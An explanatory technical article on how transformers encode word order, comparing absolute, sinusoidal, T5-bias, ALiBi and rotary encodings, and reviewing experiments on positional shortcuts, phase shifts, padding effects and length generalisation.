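# Positional shortcuts in transformers, and how absolute, relative and rotary encodings generalise to unseen positions

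## How transformers receive word order, and what counts as a positional shortcut

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, by combining information from all of its elements in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Earlier recurrent networks processed words one after another, so word order entered the calculation automatically. Transformers are faster to train because they process words in parallel, but their core calculation has no record of which word came first. Designers therefore add a position encoding, which is any mechanism that gives a transformer the position of each item in the input.

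The choice of encoding matters most when positions in the input differ from those in training, as in a longer document or a familiar sentence in an unfamiliar place. Models sometimes fail in these cases, for different reasons. Distinguishing those reasons requires some detail about how attention, the central operation of a transformer, turns a sequence into numbers.

### Attention and the order of tokens

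A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. In every layer the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token i with the key of token j to obtain an attention score:

s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

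The dot in this formula stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds up the results. Vectors that point in similar directions give a high score. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of coordinates, keeps the scores of vectors with many coordinates from growing too large to train on.

A function called softmax converts the scores into weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and each calculation is called an attention head. A small feed-forward network then applies the same function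 to every token separately.

Models that generate text add a causal mask. Before the softmax, the network sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives that token a weight of zero. Each prediction can then draw only on the tokens before it. Networks with this mask are called decoders. Encoders, such as Google's BERT, have no causal mask, so every token can draw on every other.

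Without a mask, attention gives the same result for any order of the input. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, give a short proof. Let X be a matrix with one row per token, let A be the matrix of scores, and let P be a matrix that shuffles rows. Feeding in the shuffled input PX shuffles both the rows and the columns of the scores, which become PAPᵀ. Softmax works row by row and preserves the shuffle. Multiplying by the shuffled values then gives

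P · softmax(A) · Pᵀ · P · XW = P · softmax(A) · XW

because PᵀP cancels out. The right-hand side is the original output with its rows shuffled. Every other operation in the layer treats tokens one at a time, so the same holds for the whole network. Each token ends up with exactly the vector it had before, and "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog chased the cat" produce identical vectors for "cat".

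### Absolute encodings

The most direct remedy is to number the positions and give each number its own vector. In a learned absolute encoding, the model keeps a table with one trained vector pᵢ for every position up to a maximum length, and adds it to the token's vector eᵢ at the bottom of the network:

hᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ

The score between two tokens in the first layer then splits into four parts: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. Two of these parts depend on the key's position regardless of which word is there, so a head can learn, for example, to give a high score to whatever is at position 3.

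The table ends at the maximum length L, so position L + 1 has no vector. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, adds that the table's structure does not link neighbouring rows, so the model must learn separately during training that position 137 is next to position 138.

Vaswani and colleagues preferred vectors that come from a formula. In their sinusoidal encoding, each pair of coordinates holds a sine and a cosine:

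p(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))
p(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

Each sine-cosine pair turns like a clock hand as position increases. The fastest hand goes round once in about 6.3 tokens and the slowest in close to 63,000. Moving k tokens along turns a given hand by the same angle from any starting position, so the vector at position pos + k is a fixed linear function of the vector at pos. Vaswani and colleagues expected this to help a model attend by relative position. The encoding is still absolute, because the network adds the vectors to the content and passes the sum through learned matrices, so attention scores can depend on absolute position as well as on distance.

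In their translation experiments, learned and sinusoidal vectors performed almost identically. They chose the sinusoidal formula because it is defined at every position and might therefore extend to sequences longer than those in training. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) tested this on a language model trained on 512-token passages of Wikipedia. Its predictions improved with up to 20 extra tokens, stayed level up to 50, and then deteriorated. Although the formula can supply a vector for position 600, the rest of the network was never trained with that vector.

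### Encodings that add a number for distance

In a relative encoding, position enters attention only through the distance between two tokens. The simplest versions leave the token vectors alone and adjust the score. (The formulas from here on omit the division by √d.)

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built their T5 model with a learned number b for each range of distances:

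s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ + b(range of i − j)

Each head has 32 of these numbers. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) gives the decoder form, in which distances from 0 to 15 each have their own number and larger distances share numbers in ranges that widen logarithmically. Distances 99 to 112, for example, fall into a single range. All distances beyond 128 share the same number, so the T5 bias treats a distance of 5,000 like any other beyond 128, even if the model saw none that long in training. This also means that, within one layer, the bias cannot distinguish a token 130 places back from one 500 places back. Raffel and colleagues note that later layers can recover some of this detail by combining local information from earlier ones.

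ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", is the method that Press, Smith and Lewis proposed after their sinusoidal tests. It learns nothing about position and subtracts a penalty that grows in a straight line:

s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ − m · (i − j)

Each head has its own constant slope m. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. At a distance of 100 tokens, the steepest head subtracts 50 from the score, which reduces the token's attention weight to almost zero, while the shallowest subtracts about 0.4. ALiBi therefore favours recent text, more strongly in some heads than in others. Press and colleagues also tried learning the slopes during training, but this did not extrapolate well. With the fixed slopes, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 1,024-token inputs predicted 2,048-token inputs as well as a sinusoidal model trained on inputs of that length.

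### Rotary encoding

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, looked for a way to make the score depend on distance without adding a separate term. Their solution, rotary encoding or RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For vectors with two coordinates, a query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n turns by nθ. The score becomes

s(m, n) = q · R((n − m)θ) k

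where R(α) is the matrix that rotates a vector by the angle α. The absolute positions cancel, because a dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. Turning both by the same extra amount changes neither.

For example, suppose θ = 30 degrees per token, the query is q = (1, 0) and the key is k = (1, 1). The key is at position 5 and the query is at position 7, two tokens later.

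- The key turns by 5 × 30 = 150 degrees and becomes (−1.366, −0.366).
- The query turns by 7 × 30 = 210 degrees and becomes (−0.866, −0.5).
- Their dot product is 1.183 + 0.183 = 1.366.

Now move both tokens 100 places along, to positions 105 and 107.

- The key turns by 3,150 degrees, which is eight full turns and 270 degrees, and becomes (1, −1).
- The query turns by 3,210 degrees, or eight full turns and 330 degrees, and becomes (0.866, −0.5).
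- Their dot product is 0.866 + 0.5 = 1.366.

Both rotated vectors have changed, but the score is the same. Changing the distance does change the score, which drops to −1 with the key at position 1 and the query at position 7. A weakness of using a single rotation is that scores repeat. At 30 degrees per token, a vector returns to its starting angle after 12 tokens, so a key 14 places back gets the same score as a key 2 places back.

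Real models avoid this ambiguity by using many rotations at different speeds. They split a vector of d coordinates into d/2 pairs, or channels, and rotate channel r by

θᵣ = b^(−2r/d) radians per token, for r = 0, 1, ..., d/2 − 1

and the score is the sum over all channels. The base b was 10,000 in the original design. As Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, describe the range, the fastest channel turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by roughly 1/b radians.

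*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives figures for a typical setup with 128 rotary coordinates, a base of 500,000 and a window of 32,768 tokens. Over the whole window, the fastest channel completes more than 5,215 turns, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn (less than five degrees). Fast channels therefore separate neighbouring tokens sharply but vary too quickly to give a steady signal over long stretches. Slow channels hardly change from one token to the next, and a match between two words in a slow channel scores almost the same at any distance.

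The channels between these extremes matter for longer inputs. In the same setup, the formula gives 42 channels that complete at least one turn within the window, so training exposes them to every angle. The other 22 don't complete a turn, so longer inputs can rotate them to angles that didn't occur in training.

Su and colleagues also argued that rotary scores tend to fade with distance, which they considered desirable for language. This is a weaker property than ALiBi's penalty, because each channel's contribution rises and falls with distance like a cosine. Li points out that, for a given query and key, a more distant token need not score lower.

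### The causal mask as a source of order

The proof that attention ignores order applies only to networks without a mask. A decoder with no position encoding, known as NoPE, uses the score s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ and can still compute each token's position.

Kazemnejad and colleagues prove this by constructing a suitable head. Every key in the head is identical, so all scores are equal. The value vector contains a 1 for the special token that opens every input and a 0 for all other tokens. The token at position t attends to t tokens, including itself, and gives each a weight of 1/t. Its output is therefore 1/t, which is a half at the second position and a quarter at the fourth. The feed-forward network can convert this fraction into the position number. A head in the next layer can then form a query (1, −t) at position t and a key (i, 1) at position i, whose dot product is the relative distance,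 i − t.

The construction shows what a network can represent, but training may not produce it. Barbero and colleagues object that the construction assumes the feed-forward network can approximate any function, which they regard as a practical limitation. The signal also gets weaker at later positions. The fractions for positions 10 and 11 differ by about 0.009, but those for positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by about one millionth.

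Every decoder has a causal mask, whatever explicit encoding it uses. A rotary or ALiBi decoder can therefore also infer absolute position from the mask, even though its attention scores for any given query and key depend on the distance between them.

In *Positional Encoding*, a tutorial for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Curtis and Savage describe decoder language models as converging on methods such as rotary encoding, while encoders still use a variety of methods, including learned absolute vectors in BERT-type models. Wu and colleagues describe rotary encoding and its variants as widely used in long-context language models.

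### What counts as a positional shortcut

A positional shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a token's position instead of what the task depends on, and that fails when positions change. Models can learn such rules because training data often allow several solutions. For example, a model trained to name the chaser in sentences that all have the form "The cat chased the dog" could learn either to find the subject of the verb or to report the second token. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so they get the same training score.

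Dufter and colleagues compare that sentence with "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog" to show that absolute position is often a poor guide, because the added word shifts every other word but barely affects the meaning. In the new sentence, the rule "report the second token" returns the comma after "Suddenly".

Relative encodings remove this particular rule from the attention scores, but a model could still learn a shortcut based on distance, such as that the chaser stands one token before the verb. That rule still works when "Suddenly" is added, but it fails on "The cat next door chased the dog", where the token before the verb is "door".

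A model can use position legitimately, since only word order distinguishes "the cat chased the dog" from "the dog chased the cat". Some tasks are explicitly about position, such as returning the token a fixed number of steps back. A model that counts steps is doing such a task correctly, and there is a proof that this kind of rule can generalise to new lengths in rotary models.

### How test positions can differ from training

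A phase shift adds the same constant to every position number, leaving all distances unchanged. For example, a five-token sentence might be numbered 101 to 105 instead of 1 to 5. The text is identical, so any change in the output comes from the numbering. Putting a paragraph before the sentence also shifts its positions, but this is a less clean test because the new tokens take up attention weight and alter the signal from the causal mask. With T5 bias, ALiBi or rotary encoding, a pure phase shift changes no attention score in any layer, so the output stays the same apart from rounding. Learned absolute vectors don't guarantee this, and experiments show that renumbering harms models that use them.

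Inputs longer than the training window, the longest input length used in training, contain position numbers and distances that did not occur in training. They also put more tokens into the softmax. Suppose the right token scores 5 points above all the others, which score equally. It receives about 60% of the weight among 100 others, but only about 1.5% among 10,000. This attention dilution would occur even if the position encoding worked perfectly. Success on inputs longer than the training window is called length generalisation, and a failure of it does not by itself show that the encoding is at fault.

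Positions can also be unfamiliar inside the training window, because models see few examples of long distances between tokens during training. A full window of 1,024 tokens contains 1,023 pairs at distance 1 and only 24 at distance 1,000. Real data make the imbalance worse because many examples are short. Kazemnejad and colleagues plotted instruction lengths in two datasets used to fine-tune language models and found that the median was quite short compared with the maximum.

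The encodings respond differently to phase shifts and longer inputs:

| Encoding | Every position number shifted | Input longer than the training window |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Different vectors, so scores can change | No vector exists |
| Sinusoidal | Different vectors, so scores can change | Vectors exist, but the network has not trained on them |
| T5 bias | Scores unchanged | Distances past 128 share one learned number |
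| ALiBi | Scores unchanged | Penalty grows past any value in training |
| Rotary | Scores unchanged | Slow channels reach new angles |
| None (NoPE) | No numbers to shift | The implicit signal 1/t falls below any value in training |

### Three explanations of a failure

A model may fail at new positions because it has learned to rely on position. This reliance is a positional shortcut, and it would cause failures even at positions that training covered thoroughly. The remedy is to vary where the answer appears in the training data, so that a rule such as reporting the second token stops working and training no longer rewards it.

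Another possible cause is that the positions were rarely or never trained. The model may have learned the right rule, but the rule depends on some numbers that did not occur in training. The simplest example is a table of learned vectors with missing rows. Rotary encoding has a subtler version of this problem. Doubling the input length sends the 22 slow channels of the earlier example to angles that did not occur in training, while the fast channels repeat angles they have passed through thousands of times. Li gives this as the reason rotary models have difficulty past their training length, and stresses that being able to compute a position does not mean the model can use it.

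Finally, the encoding itself may be unable to express what the task needs. T5 uses a single number for all distances beyond 128, so it cannot tell them apart, at least within one layer. Wu and colleagues argue that rotary attention has a more fundamental limit. A head needs fast channels to distinguish neighbouring positions, but those channels can also reverse which of two words scores higher when only their distance changes. They derive a context length beyond which, under specified conditions, a given comparison of scores in a single head must have at least one of these problems. Further training can change how a model uses the channels, but it cannot remove a limit that follows from the rotation formula.

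These explanations are easy to confuse because one observation often fits all of them. A drop in accuracy at twice the training length could come from a shortcut, unfamiliar angles, a limit of the encoding or attention dilution. Controlled changes help rule some out. If a model fails when a sentence is renumbered within the range of well-trained positions, missing vectors are not the cause, which suggests that the model learned to rely on position. If training on longer inputs restores accuracy, the encoding was not the obstacle at that length. It may still be unclear whether the extra training supplied the missing positions or replaced a rule that had depended on position.

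## Renumbering a sentence in models with learned absolute positions

Most large language models still used learned absolute encodings when Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) published *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*. They changed the position numbers of sentences in eleven language models, staying within the models' training windows, and concluded that models with learned absolute encodings rely too much on position. Other experiments support part of that conclusion and cast doubt on the rest.

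A model with a table of learned position vectors could still learn to process a sentence the same way wherever it starts. Developers usually pack several sentences into each training window, so sentences begin at many positions. The experiment tested how far models had learned to do this.

### How the experiment shifted positions

A phase shift of k gives a sentence of n tokens the position numbers k + 1 to k + n, so the vector that enters the network for token i becomes

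hᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ₊ₖ

Sinha and colleagues changed the sentence's position numbers instead of adding text before it, because earlier text can change how a model rates a sentence.

Every model did badly in the first trials, partly because of special tokens, which are markers that developers add to the text, for example to open an input or separate sentences. RoBERTa and BART open each input with a classification token, which had moved along with the sentence in these trials. Returning it to position 1 improved the results significantly, and adding an end-of-sentence marker before the sentence improved them markedly again. The marker probably helps because it separates packed sentences in the pretraining data, so a sentence that follows it looks more like one from the middle of a training window.

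The main experiments therefore used both markers for every model, with substitutes where a model had no classification token. At a shift of 100, the opening token was at position 1, the end-of-sentence marker was at 102 and the sentence started at 103. Distances within the sentence stay the same, but the opening token is 100 positions further away, so this isn't quite a pure phase shift.

All eleven models had learned absolute encodings:

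| Family | Type | Parameters | Positions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 123 and 325 million | 512 |
| BART | Encoder and decoder | 140 and 400 million | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 125 and 345 million | 1,024 |
| OPT | Decoder | 125 and 350 million; 2.7, 13 and 30 billion | 2,048 |

### Grammar judgements and the zero-position bias

The first test used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. Sinha and colleagues tested the models with fewer than a billion parameters, varying the shift in steps of 10.

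As the shift grew, accuracy fell sharply in BART, GPT-2 and OPT, and the pure decoders, GPT-2 and OPT, did worst. RoBERTa's scores held up well. Its smaller position table limited its test to shifts of up to 300, while the other models were tested up to about 800, but the difference also appeared at small shifts. The researchers measured how far each attention head reached in 5,000 BLiMP sentences at shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300. The pattern changed drastically in every layer of both GPT-2 models, less in BART and much less in RoBERTa.

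They suggest that the causal mask explains the difference. In training, the position a decoder could infer from the mask always matched the position vector. After a shift of 100, the decoder can still infer from the mask that a token is third in the input, but the token has the vector for position 103. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so this conflict doesn't arise. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

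The researchers also recorded which shift gave each sentence its lowest perplexity. If the starting position made no difference, each shift from 0 to 800 in steps of 10 would come out best for about 1% of sentences. In the larger of the two GPT-2 models, more than 70% of sentences had their lowest perplexity at a shift of zero, which Sinha and colleagues call a severe zero-position bias. The smaller GPT-2 and the 350-million-parameter OPT also favoured zero, but the scales on their charts are marked only up to 20% and 10%. The strength of the bias therefore varied greatly even between models of similar design.

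### Prompted tasks

The second test asked whether the problem extends to practical tasks and whether larger models avoid it. It used OPT, a family of decoders that Meta released in 2022, on six tasks:

- COPA: choosing the cause or effect of an event
- PIQA: physical common sense
- WinoGrande: finding what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- ARC Easy: school science questions
- MRPC: judging whether two sentences mean the same
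- RTE: judging whether one text supports another

The zero-shot prompt contained only the question, and the five-shot prompt also had five solved examples before it. Shifts ranged from 0 to 1,000.

Zero-shot accuracy fell sharply as the shift grew on every task except MRPC, where it stayed fairly stable in the smaller models. Five-shot accuracy fell less, by 2% to 40%. Larger models were more sensitive to the shift than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may need more data to learn how words relate at every position, because natural text covers few of the possible combinations. Some of the difference may also arise because small models that are already close to guessing have little accuracy to lose.

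Some prompts did best at non-zero shifts. The 30-billion-parameter OPT scored highest on zero-shot MRPC at a shift of 300, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored highest on five-shot RTE at the same shift. For some prompts, accuracy was higher at a shift of 1,000 than at zero. The researchers propose that a shift can land on a "sweet spot" where biases from pretraining happen to help.

Chance could also produce such results. The RTE test had only 277 questions, and OPT's accuracy on it ranged from roughly 47% to 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A score in that range has a standard error of about three percentage points, so when many shifts are tested, a non-zero one could easily score best by luck. These cases show that accuracy does not fall steadily as the shift grows, but they are weak evidence that particular positions are better.

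### Position-specific overfitting in fine-tuning

In the third test, Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned the eight smaller models on MRPC, RTE and CoLA (which asks whether a sentence is grammatical). They trained each model at a shift of 0, 100, 200 or 300 and then evaluated it at all four, giving sixteen combinations for each task. They chose small datasets to limit how much fine-tuning would alter the position vectors, and repeated the runs with five random seeds.

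Performance dropped in all models when the evaluation shift differed from the training shift. The drop was largest on CoLA, which is scored by the correlation between predicted and true labels. Averaged over all models, the CoLA score ranged from about 0.55 to 0.35 across the combinations of training and evaluation shifts. For the larger GPT-2, it ranged from about 0.5 to nearly zero, the score expected from guessing.

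Models fine-tuned and tested at the same non-zero shift also did worse than models fine-tuned and tested at zero, so fine-tuning didn't fully compensate for the change in numbering. The position vectors at the shifted positions may be less useful, or the models may handle high position numbers poorly when there is almost no text before them.

### Reliance on position or an unfamiliar input

When GPT-2 trained on ordinary text, a token at position 103 always had tokens at every earlier position. The phase-shift experiment placed a token at that position after only two markers and a gap. A model could fail on this input and still process sentences well at position 103 in a real document.

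In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 and five OPT models on BLiMP with up to 1,000 tokens of real text before each sentence. When the text consisted of unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, its length had no significant effect on accuracy in any model. As in the renumbering experiments, the test sentences reached high position numbers, but here text filled the positions before them. The position vectors for the later part of the window are therefore trained well enough for grammar judgements.

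The content of the earlier text did affect accuracy when it resembled the test sentence. Ungrammatical sentences with the same type of error, placed before it, lowered the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT by more than 70 percentage points. This supports removing earlier text from the phase-shift experiment, although doing so created the unusual input.

Research on GPT-2's internal workings helps to explain why the opening token was so important. Many transformers have an attention sink, usually the first token, which absorbs attention not needed elsewhere. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that tokens in the second half of a 40-token input gave the first position an average of about 56% of their attention in the layers studied in the smaller GPT-2. Replacing the first position vector with the second reduced this to under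 2%, while erasing the first token's own vector and keeping its position vector left it at 56%.

GPT-2's sink therefore depends on the vector for the first position. If every token moves to a higher position, the sink disappears, and the attention it would have absorbed must go to other tokens. Keeping a token at the start restores the sink. GPT-2 thus relies on absolute position for its general operation, not as a rule for judging grammar. Losing the sink also cannot explain the drops that remained in the main experiments, because those experiments kept an opening token in place.

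In a code example that accompanied the study, the larger GPT-2 completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" under normal position numbering and with "the" after a shift of 10. The shifted version also adds two special tokens, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the numbering.

There is also evidence that GPT-2 often uses the distance between positions internally. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) examines the attention terms that involve position vectors. If a model uses only distance, a term that compares two positions keeps the same value when both shift by the same amount, and a term that involves one position has the same value everywhere. Both properties often held approximately in trained transformers, including GPT-2. The proposed reason is that grammar is largely the same throughout a document, except near its beginning,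 so training favours an algorithm that does not depend on the starting point.

The two sets of results are compatible if GPT-2 works roughly by distance in the middle of a window but treats the start differently. The grammar test shows that GPT-2's probabilities depend on absolute position when a sentence stands alone. It doesn't show that GPT-2 handles sentences poorly late in a full window, and the experiment with Wikipedia text contradicts that for grammar. The drops on prompted tasks are also ambiguous. They were smaller when five solved examples came before the question, which suggests that the lack of preceding text caused part of the drops.

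The fine-tuning results are better evidence of a positional shortcut. When a model trained at a shift of 100 failed at a shift of 200, the early positions were nearly empty in both conditions, so this unusual input cannot explain the difference. Models trained at a shift of 100 also lost accuracy at zero shift, for which pretraining had prepared them best. The models must have tied their classification rule to the position numbers in the examples during fine-tuning.

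### A phase shift in ordinary use

Fine-tuned classifiers can undergo the same shift by accident. Servers process texts in batches, adding padding tokens to the shorter ones to make all the lengths equal. The attention mask excludes the padding, but if the padding is on the left and the software numbers tokens by column, a text of L tokens in a row of width T receives the numbers T − L to T − 1. The same text then gets different position numbers in rows of different widths.

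*Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) measured the effect on sentiment, topic and emotion classifiers. Changing only the width of the padding changed 20.1% of the labels from GPT-2-style classifiers trained from scratch, perhaps because some position vectors had too little training. The figure was 40% for publicly available GPT-2 models, where that explanation is less plausible because they were fully pretrained before the researchers fine-tuned them. Under the same left padding, Qwen3, which uses rotary encoding, changed no labels in 29,463 comparisons.

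The researchers then trained GPT-2-style classifiers with position numbers that counted only the real tokens, starting from zero. These models changed no labels in 25,986 comparisons. When the researchers restored column numbering in these models, 22% of the labels changed. This is clearer evidence that the numbering is the cause than the original phase-shift experiment provided, because the padded inputs contain no extra markers and no gap.

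Correcting the numbers only after training worked less well. It reduced accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points in classifiers trained with column numbers. Among fifteen fine-tuned versions of the public GPT-2, it almost eliminated label changes, but five versions began to give every text the same label. Kasa and colleagues point out that a constant answer is perfectly stable but useless. Using the same numbering in training and deployment avoided the problem with almost no effect on accuracy.

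### Why the test cannot find a fault in relative encodings

Qwen3's result occurs because absolute positions cancel in rotary scores, and a shift doesn't affect T5 bias or ALiBi either. None of these encodings adds position vectors to the tokens, so the first layer receives the same vectors as before and produces the same outputs. The same is then true of every later layer, up to the final prediction. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025) proves this kind of invariance by treating the shift as an orthogonal transformation, which leaves dot products unchanged.

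Kasa and colleagues prove a version of this result for padded inputs, provided that the mask excludes all padding and the classifier reads its answer from the same real token each time. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, since a different padding width can still alter rounding. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), shifting the positions of "The capital of France is" likewise did not affect the output of Llama 3, which uses rotary encoding.

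Relative and rotary models are therefore guaranteed to pass this test, so passing it gives no information about what they have learned. A rotary model that always named the word before the verb as the subject would give the same answers at every shift, even when they were wrong. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply to relative encodings. Other interventions, such as scrambling the position numbers, can test rotary models because they change the distances between tokens. The template with a fixed opening token would also change some attention scores in a rotary model, because it moves the sentence further from that token.

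### Training with random offsets

If models learn to depend on absolute position because it is predictable in training, making it unpredictable should help. Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues had already tried this in machine translation in *SHAPE* (2021). Their method adds a random integer between 0 and a maximum K to every position in a training sequence. The offset is redrawn each time the model sees the sentence, so a rule based on absolute positions no longer works reliably, but the distances between tokens remain informative. At test time the offset is zero.

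The method needs no change to the network and adds almost no computation. The experiments used a 61-million-parameter English-to-German translation model and a maximum offset of 500. The model's position vectors were sinusoidal rather than learned, as they are in GPT-2 and OPT, so the results apply to those models only by analogy, although both kinds of encoding allow a network to depend on absolute positions.

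To test directly for dependence on position, Kiyono and colleagues joined ten neighbouring sentences into each training sequence. They took 10,000 of these sequences, moved the first sentence to the end, and scored the models' translations of that sentence with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The ordinary model's score fell from 28.81 to 20.74, while the score of the model with random offsets fell only from 28.51 to 27.06.

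This result avoids the main objection to the phase-shift experiment, because the moved sentence had nine real sentences before it and its new positions had occurred in training. Moving a sentence also changes its context, but this affected both models equally, so most of the ordinary model's loss must come from how it had learned to use position. The researchers also compared the encoder's internal vectors at offsets of 0, 100, 250 and 500. The vectors were almost identical at every offset in the model trained with random offsets, but not in the ordinary model.

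The method also improved translation of new text in two of three conditions:

| Training data | Ordinary sinusoidal | Relative encoding | Random offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sentences | 30.46 | 30.54 | 30.49 |
| No sentence over 50 tokens | 29.22 | 29.86 | 29.80 |
| Ten sentences joined together | 38.23 | Training too slow | 39.09 |

The relative encoding was an earlier design that learns a vector for each distance up to 16. The three methods performed equally on standard data. When training left out long sentences, random offsets matched the relative encoding and beat the ordinary model by about 0.6 points. The gain on joined sentences was about 0.9 points, although the test sequences were no longer than those in training. Only the scores for standard data are averages over several runs, so the exact size of the smaller differences is uncertain.

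On the joined sentences, the improvement was greatest for rare words. Kiyono and colleagues explain that a rare word appears at only a few positions in the training data, and random offsets place it at many more. The offsets therefore supply missing combinations of word and position, as well as making rules based on absolute position unreliable. The translation scores do not show how much each effect contributed. The same sinusoidal vectors worked much better after a change in training alone, so the absolute encoding itself was not the obstacle.

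A model trained with offsets can still memorise particular distances. The survey *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (2023) describes a follow-up by Likhomanenko and colleagues that also moved individual positions by different random amounts and multiplied all positions by a random factor. Both changes alter distances as well as absolute numbers. Other researchers have used randomised position numbers to prepare models for inputs longer than those in training.

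## Fetching a token a fixed number of steps back with four encodings

Longer inputs can show how a relative encoding handles distances that did not occur in training, which renumbering a sentence cannot do because it leaves the distances between tokens unchanged. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) uses longer inputs to compare encodings on a task small enough to analyse mathematically. A transformer reads a sequence of random tokens and must copy the one K places before the end. For the sequence 7, 3, 12, 5, 9 and K = 2, the answer is 12. Because the tokens are random, their identities don't reveal which one to copy, so the model has to find it by position.

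### Accuracy at up to three times the training length

The main model had one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network. There were 20 possible tokens, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained the model on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48.

With K = 1, the rotary model's accuracy fell gradually from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48. The model with learned absolute vectors also scored 100% at training lengths but only about 7% on longer sequences. These figures are averages over eight training runs. With K = 2, the rotary model still scored 100% at 48 tokens.

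ALiBi scored about 97% with K = 1 but only 11% to 13% with K = 2. Its penalty always favours nearer tokens, and because the tokens were random, their content could not offset this. The head therefore attended mainly to the first token back instead of the second. This is a limit of the encoding, so more training would not help a single head. A two-layer model could in principle reach the second token back by copying from one step back in each layer, but the ALiBi test used only one layer.

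A T5-style bias can learn a separate number for each short distance, so it could pick out the right token for any K tested. But its accuracy fell from 100% to 44% on longer sequences, for reasons related to attention dilution.

The comparison left out models with no position encoding. A single layer without position encoding could not do the task, because shuffling the earlier tokens would not change its output at the last token.

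### Why the rule transfers under rotary encoding

Absolute positions cancel in rotary scores, so sequence length doesn't affect the scores. The same two tokens, placed 2 positions apart, get the same score in a sequence of 48 tokens as in one of 16.

The next step is to find which distance the head prefers. Since the tokens are random, Singh and colleagues average the score over all of them. They split each query into the average query and a deviation that depends on the token, and do the same for each key. The deviations of two different tokens are independent and average to zero. At a distance D, this leaves

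average score(D) = Σ rᵢ cos(Dθᵢ − φᵢ)

where θᵢ is the angle that channel i turns per token, rᵢ is the strength of the channel, and φᵢ is the angle between the average query and the average key in it. The sum is largest when every cosine equals 1. For this to happen at D = K, each φᵢ must equal Kθᵢ, up to whole turns, which gives

average score(D) = Σ rᵢ cos((D − K)θᵢ)

The head learns an average query that points in the same direction as the average key once that key is rotated by K steps. The trained models roughly matched this description. With K = 2, rotating the average key by two steps raised its cosine similarity with the average query from 0.07 to 0.83.

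The preferred distance then stays the same at every length, as long as no newly available distance scores higher. Training on 16-token sequences, which contain distances only up to 15, cannot correct a head that would give a high score to distance 30. In the earlier example with a single 30-degree channel, a head that learned to prefer D = 2 on sequences of up to 12 tokens would, on average, score the token 14 places back just as highly in a longer sequence.

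Using many channels makes such a tie unlikely. Singh and colleagues calculated the sum for channels of equal strength at three rotary bases. At distances four or more places from the target, the highest score was 67% to 79% of the peak, depending on the base. The trained rotary heads also preferred the correct distance in every run and at every length tested, but the longest was only 48 tokens.

A further experiment showed that rotary encoding does not guarantee transfer by itself. The researchers replaced the softmax with raw scores divided by the sequence length. The scores still depended on position only through distance, but accuracy fell from 96% at training length to 7% at 48 tokens. Training had fitted the scores only at the distances it covered, so scores at new distances could be as large as those at familiar ones.

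With softmax, training produced the aligned query and key described above. Singh and colleagues prove that only this alignment gives the target distance the highest average score the channels could produce. They don't prove that training will always find it.

### Why the absolute head stays tied to trained positions

With learned absolute vectors, the score between the last token, n, and an earlier token, t, depends on the sums eₙ + pₙ and eₜ + pₜ, where e is the token's vector and p its position vector. The longest training sequence has 16 tokens, so training uses only the first 16 rows of the position table. Changing row 17 would not change the training loss, which measures the model's errors, so the gradient used to adjust that row is zero.

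Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. For an unused row, this is the only change:

pⱼ ← (1 − ηλ)pⱼ

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The row keeps its random starting values if there is no decay, and shrinks towards zero if there is. Either way, it contains no information about the task.

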